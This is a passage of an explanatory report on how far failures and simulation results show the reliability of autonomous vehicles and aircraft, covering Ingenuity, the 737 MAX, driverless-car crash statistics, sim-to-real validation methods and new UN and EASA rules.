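NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars between 2021 and 2024. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so the helicopter had to fly without a pilot. It calculated its motion from accelerometers and gyroscopes, whose errors build up over time. To correct those errors, a camera pointing at the ground took 30 images a second, and software tracked how features such as pebbles moved from one image to the next.

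On flight 6, in May 2021, one image was lost between the camera and the navigation software about 54 seconds after take-off. The loss itself would hardly have mattered, but it gave every later image the wrong timestamp, so the software compared each image with where the helicopter had been at a different moment.

At 4 metres per second, the helicopter moves 13 centimetres in the 33 milliseconds between images. If the timestamps were wrong by that interval, each image would seem to show a 13-centimetre position error even if the position estimate was perfect. This false error would also change whenever the helicopter sped up, slowed down or tilted. Ingenuity kept correcting for errors like these and began to swing back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees.

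It still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its target. NASA credited the large stability margin engineers had built into the flight controller. Engineers had also designed the software to ignore the camera in the last part of the descent, so the false corrections stopped before touchdown. The camera had taken good images throughout, and the fault was in how the system delivered them.

Ingenuity made its last flight, Flight 72, in January 2024. The helicopter was supposed to climb straight up to 12 metres, hover and come down, so that its operators could work out where it was. Its designers had developed the navigation system for flat, textured ground, but this flight was over sand ripples with few stones or other features. About 20 seconds after take-off, the software could no longer find enough features to track.

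NASA's investigators think the navigation errors left the helicopter moving sideways too fast when it touched down. Most likely, it hit the slope of a sand ripple hard and tipped abruptly, and the strain broke its rotor blades. The investigators had only limited flight data and photographs taken afterwards, so they could not be certain of the details.

The camera worked on this flight too, and the images arrived correctly, but the smooth sand below didn't provide enough information to measure sideways motion. A second camera of the same kind would have had the same problem.

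### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the first in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both involved a flight-control program called MCAS, which was designed to push the nose down when the wing met the air at so steep an angle that it could stall, or lose much of its lift.

Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, called the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Indonesian aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On the Ethiopian aircraft, it jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the other sensor read about 15. Investigators disagreed about the cause of the second fault, but American and French officials thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

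In both cases, a false reading indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push it down. When the pilots used their electric switches to move the tail back, MCAS paused for five seconds, then pushed the nose down again because the false reading had not changed. On the Indonesian flight, the captain moved the tail back more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

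Each accident began with a faulty sensor reading and became fatal because of how MCAS responded to it. Comparing that reading with the second sensor's would have exposed the fault on both aircraft. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and does not activate MCAS if the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now also activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

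The case involves simulators, though for testing rather than training. Boeing had used a simulator to study how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that those tests had not included the faulty angle sensor that could cause the activation. On the real flights, the sensor's false readings also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots faced several alarms at once, which the simulator tests had not reproduced.

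### Why these cases do not give failure rates

One well-documented accident can prove that a particular kind of failure is possible. It can't show how often the failure happens. To estimate that, investigators need to know how many failures occurred and how far the vehicles travelled in similar conditions. If $N$ is the number of reported crashes, $p$ is the share of crashes that get reported and $d$ is the distance travelled, the estimated crash rate is

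$$\lambda = \frac{N}{p\,d}$$

For Tesla, only $N$ is known: nine crashes were reported. If cars had driven 10 million kilometres with FSD in poor visibility and every crash was reported, there would have been one crash every 1.1 million kilometres. If they had driven 1 billion kilometres and only a third of the crashes were reported, there would have been one every 37 million. These distances and reporting rates are invented, but NHTSA's summaries don't rule out either case.

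NHTSA does not seem to know the distance either. In its July letter, it asks Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated into FSD, other assistance modes and manual driving. Even those totals would not show how many miles the cars drove in fog or glare. According to one of the posts NHTSA quotes, Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. This figure covers the whole fleet, so it does not show how FSD performs in dust.

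The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have caused under-reporting. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) notes that redactions in federal records also limit what the public can learn. The crashes it reports involved FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, so they cannot simply be added to the nine.

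Sometimes it isn't clear which system was in control. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on or that poor visibility played any part.

Companies and crews can leave important facts out of their reports. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about its 2023 collision did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later paid fines over its reporting. The Indonesian 737 MAX had a similar MCAS failure on the flight before the crash. That crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but they did not record the full problem in the aircraft's log, so the next crew had less warning.

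Successful recoveries are even harder to count. If a Tesla driver sees fog ahead and takes over, or the visibility software gives a warning in time, there is usually no crash to investigate. Crash reports alone therefore can't show what share of dangerous situations the software handles correctly.

At the time of its recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That range spans a factor of ten, and the estimate came from the company whose car had failed. The next section covers how much driving it takes to measure such rare events.

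Developers can still use a single failure to improve a system, for instance by recreating the failure in a simulator and testing new software against it, but the fix may not work on the road. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA is now investigating whether that update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed it.

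## How far does success in simulation count as evidence of reliability?

Serious failures are so rare that it can take years of real testing to learn how often they happen. Simulation can make a limited number of real tests more informative if simulated and real results are correlated. However, simulation provides no evidence about dangers the simulator leaves out.

### What a record without failures proves

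Suppose a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system with a failure rate above $3/n$ would pass all $n$ trials less than one time in 20. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

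In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years.

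Even a very safe car could easily fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of it. After one death, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3 divided by the distance to about 4.7 divided by the distance, so the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total.

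Injury rates are easier to measure because injuries are more common than deaths. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. The same 100 cars could drive that far in about nine weeks. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a car could be better than people at avoiding minor collisions and worse at avoiding severe ones.

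The calculation is also valid only if the system stays the same. A software update can change the failure rate, so strictly the count should start again after each one. Companies with many cars on the road collect miles much faster than a test fleet does. But if a person supervises every car, a trip without a crash is evidence about the car and the driver together.

Flight tests involve far fewer trials than simulations. If HAVE HEAT's 27 successful intercepts were its only attempts, and were independent and made under similar conditions, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 10.5%. But the intercepts took place on only eight flights, and attempts on the same flight share the weather, software version and sensor calibration. If those shared conditions decided every result, there were only eight independent trials, and the bound rises to 31%.

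### Making real tests go further

Developers can repeat each real test in a simulator and then simulate many other situations. The extra runs show whether the real tests happened to be easier or harder than usual, so developers can correct for the difference. Statisticians call this method control variates.

Suppose a car makes 50 test drives, and its closest distance to another vehicle averages 10.4 metres. The average is 10.9 metres in simulated copies of those drives, but 10.5 metres over thousands of simulated drives. This suggests that the 50 drives had about 0.4 metres more room than usual, and subtracting this from the real average gives a corrected estimate of 10.0 metres. The simulator's distances are half a metre too large in the paired drives, but a constant error like this cancels out when one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

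In general, if $F$ is a real result and $G$ a simulated one, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar F_n - \beta\left(\bar G_n - \bar G_k\right)$$

Here $\bar F_n$ and $\bar G_n$ are averages over the $n$ paired trials, and $\bar G_k$ is the average over $k$ additional simulated trials. The factor $\beta$ sets the size of the correction and was 1 in the example. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value of $\beta$ and the variance that results. Their formula implies that the estimate is as precise as one from

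$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\dfrac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2}$$

real trials, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If $k$ is so large that the simulator's mean is known precisely, this becomes $n/(1-\rho^2)$. The table gives the equivalent number of real trials for 50 paired ones.

| Correlation | Simulator's mean known precisely | Only 200 extra simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
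| 0.3 | 55 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 263 | 142 |
| 0.99 | about 2,500 | 232 |

A correlation of 0.9 is a demanding standard for pass-or-fail tests. Suppose a system fails 10% of its simulated trials and 10% of its real ones. At a correlation of 0.9, 91% of the trials that fail in reality also fail when simulated. At 0.3, only 37% do, and the simulator adds almost nothing.

Luo and colleagues tried the method on a real self-driving car. They used 138 recorded drives through junctions, simulated copies of those drives and 781 additional simulated drives. The simulator used a neural network to reconstruct recorded scenes. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the real and simulated results correlated so strongly that the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. On curved roads, with 75 real drives and 423 additional simulated ones, the variance of the estimate for the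 same measure fell by 69.5%.

These are impressive savings, but the closest distance probably depends heavily on the scene. A crowded junction leaves little room in both versions, whatever the driving software does. A high correlation on this measure therefore doesn't prove that the simulator reproduces the software's mistakes.

The method hardly helped with a four-legged robot. The team measured how far its simulation-trained policy deviated from speed commands in 200 real trials and their simulated copies. The correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07. A learned function that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. But training that function required 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance of the final estimate was only about 6% lower than with the real trials alone.

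Developers also have to estimate the correlation, and with few trials they can get it wrong. If 50 pairs of roughly normal results show a correlation of 0.9, the true value could plausibly be between 0.83 and 0.94. The equivalent number of real trials could then be anywhere from 160 to 446. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that when trials are few, an optimistic choice of $\beta$ can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value more often than they should.

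Ordinary control variates require matching real and simulated trials, but developers often have real recordings from an older version of the software and simulations of the new one. *X4Val* (2026) extends the method to such unmatched data by training a model to relate the two. This could reduce the testing that developers must repeat after an update, provided that the relationship the model learned still holds for the new software.

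Control variates are much less useful for proving that failures are rare. If a system passes all 50 real trials, the real results don't vary, so developers can't calculate how they correlate with simulated ones. The upper bound on the failure rate stays at 5.8%, even if the simulated copies all pass too. Luo and colleagues say their method covers average performance, and they leave rare, extreme cases to future work. They also assume the trials represent normal use, whereas developers often collect data from unusually difficult situations.

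### Do simulator scores predict real ones?

Control variates use the correlation between one policy's simulated and real results across many situations. To choose between policies, developers need the average scores of several policies in simulation to correlate with their average scores in reality. The first correlation can be strong when the second is weak. For example, a simulator may correctly show that every policy has trouble in fog, but not which policy performs best.

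Kadian and colleagues called the second kind the sim-to-real correlation coefficient in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). It is +1 if real scores rise with simulated scores along a straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. In the indoor-navigation simulator where policies had learned to slide along walls, simulated scores poorly predicted which policy would do better in the real world. They predicted this much better after the researchers removed the sliding and tuned the simulator.

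The paper also points out that a simulator can produce policies that do well on real robots and still be bad for testing them. If scores in the simulator don't correlate with scores on real robots, developers can't use the simulator to decide whether a change to a policy is an improvement.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports that simulation scores predicted real results much better when the simulation copied the real set-up. On four tasks with two kinds of robot hand or arm, the correlation with real results was 0.895 for those simulations and −0.475 for a general benchmark, meaning that policies with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse in reality. The policies in the study learned from real demonstrations. Scores may be less reliable for policies trained in simulation, which can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

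Recent simulators for robot arms have also produced high correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated scores and the results of 752 real trials of picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but they were less certain and based on fewer real trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks. Combining tests at several levels of difficulty may have raised that figure, because harder tests lower both simulated and real scores even if the simulator cannot distinguish between the policies.

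A high correlation can also hide a wrong choice. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 88% and 40% of real trials, and in 70%, 75% and 30% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.99, but the simulator puts the second-best policy first. Without the weakest policy, the correlation of the remaining two is −1. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which concerns robots that act on camera images and written instructions, therefore recommends measures based on ranking. One of them, mean maximum rank violation, gives more weight to a wrong ranking if the real difference is large:

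$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly ranked}\,]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real score of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. In the example, the result is 1.3 percentage points, because the two policies that the simulator misordered have almost the same real score. If the simulator had swapped the policies that score 88% and 40%, the result would be 32 points.

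There is much less evidence of this kind for aircraft. Agyei and colleagues tested five controllers on a small drone, and the correlation between the controllers' errors in simulation and in flight was 0.19. The two best controllers in simulation were also the two best in flight, in the same order, so the simulator was more useful for choosing a controller than that figure suggests. With only five controllers, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.8 to 0.9.

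Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates does not show that a policy is reliable. If three policies succeed in 80%, 90% and 100% of simulated trials but in 40%, 50% and 60% of real ones, the simulator ranks them correctly, but the best policy still fails in 40% of real trials.

### Testing rare events faster

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so developers can save time by making dangerous situations more common. This is called accelerated testing. They then reduce the weight of each crash to allow for how rarely its situation would have occurred in normal traffic:

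$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

Here $F(x_i)$ is 1 if situation $x_i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the situation's normal probability, and $q$ is its probability in the accelerated test.

Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the test car hits it 2% of the time when it does. If the test car never crashes otherwise, its crash rate is 1 in 500,000 encounters. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 crashes, or 50 million ordinary simulated encounters. If the simulation makes the car ahead brake sharply in half of all encounters, 100 crashes take only about 10,000 encounters. Because sharp braking is now 5,000 times as common, each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash, and the estimated rate is still 1 in 500,000.

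This is harder for long drives, because the ratios for successive moments multiply. If the normal probability is 10% higher than the test probability at each of 100 moments, the final weight is nearly 14,000. A few runs with enormous weights can then dominate the estimate. To deal with this problem, Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to behave dangerously at the few moments that affect safety and to drive normally the rest of the time (*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023). They also tested a real car on tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

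Accelerated testing tracks how likely each situation is, so it gives a failure rate, unlike the search for harmful faults that Tian and colleagues ran on Baidu's driving software.

The estimated rate is only as accurate as the probabilities assumed for normal conditions. If real drivers brake sharply five times as often as the simulator's developers assumed, the estimate is five times too low. Running more simulations would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

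A hazard that the simulator leaves out has no effect on the estimate. It never appears in the runs, so testers cannot make it more common or weight it. For example, Boeing could have repeated its simulator tests of MCAS a million times without producing the extra alarms that the pilots faced.

The total failure rate is the sum of a part that the simulator can reproduce and a part that it can't:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{modelled}} + \lambda_{\text{missing}}$$

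Suppose accelerated testing correctly shows that the modelled hazards cause one fatal crash every billion miles, and the real cars have driven 30 million miles without a fatal crash. Under the zero-failure bound, hazards missing from the simulation could still cause a fatal crash every 10 million miles, 100 times as often. Billions more simulated miles would not lower that bound. The driving policy trained in Gigaflow has no real mileage, so even a very good simulated record can't limit how often the missing hazards might cause a fatal crash.

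Developers can add each new failure to the simulator so that it covers hazards it previously left out. This reduces the danger from failures that have already happened somewhere, but developers still need real driving to find the others.

### What the UN rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved rules for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and road trials, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A simulator is credible in this sense if there is enough evidence that it is accurate for the particular use.

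The forum, which is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. The first, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a model for national rules and does not bind manufacturers directly. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, lists 12 parties that voted for the regulation on 24 June, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written notice if it finds that it can't.

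The second text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. It was still a draft on 30 July, according to a treaty notice the United Nations (2026) issued that day, although UN News had reported in June that the new rules would probably enter into force in about a month. The regulation becomes law for the countries that accept it unless more than a fifth of the parties object by 30 January 2027.

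According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on fixed pass-fail tests than on other kinds of evidence. Manufacturers must have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough, and monitor their vehicles after sale.

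No practical road test before approval could show that a new car's death rate is as low as a human driver's, but a large fleet can provide that evidence later. If 1,000 cars each drove as much as a test car in RAND's example, they would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. But this approach exposes the public to the remaining risk while the evidence accumulates.

An amendment to the global text, which UNECE published two weeks before the vote, requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the full set of connected programs, including those that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and traffic. A manufacturer might write that it has checked its camera model in daylight and light rain but not in fog. An inspector could then reject a claim about fog that rests on that model alone. Matched-scene sensor tests are one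 way to establish such limits.

London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft also requires manufacturers to record their assumptions and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. He says it sets no minimum fidelity but calls for quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and benefits if manufacturers think they need very accurate ones.

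Regulators still have to work out how to apply these requirements. A draft guidance document from UNECE explains how to assess a simulator's credibility but adds no new obligations. In separate talks about letting manufacturers replace some physical tests with virtual ones, UNECE lists the levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty and the size of safety margins as unresolved. How much a simulated pass counts as evidence depends on all three. For example, if a simulator's stopping distances can be wrong by 2 metres, a car that stops 1 metre short of a pedestrian in simulation could hit a pedestrian on the road.

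Earlier rules already covered simulation. A European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles includes criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. The United Nations rules on driver-assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for the car, include an annex on the same subject.

### Aviation's rules for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is at an earlier stage. In 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07) in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The notice is a proposal for consultation and has no legal force. EASA's earlier concept paper on machine learning, dated to March 2024 in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, is non-binding guidance.

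EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. An aircraft flown by a learned policy with no human involvement would fall outside those two levels. The specifications are general, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.
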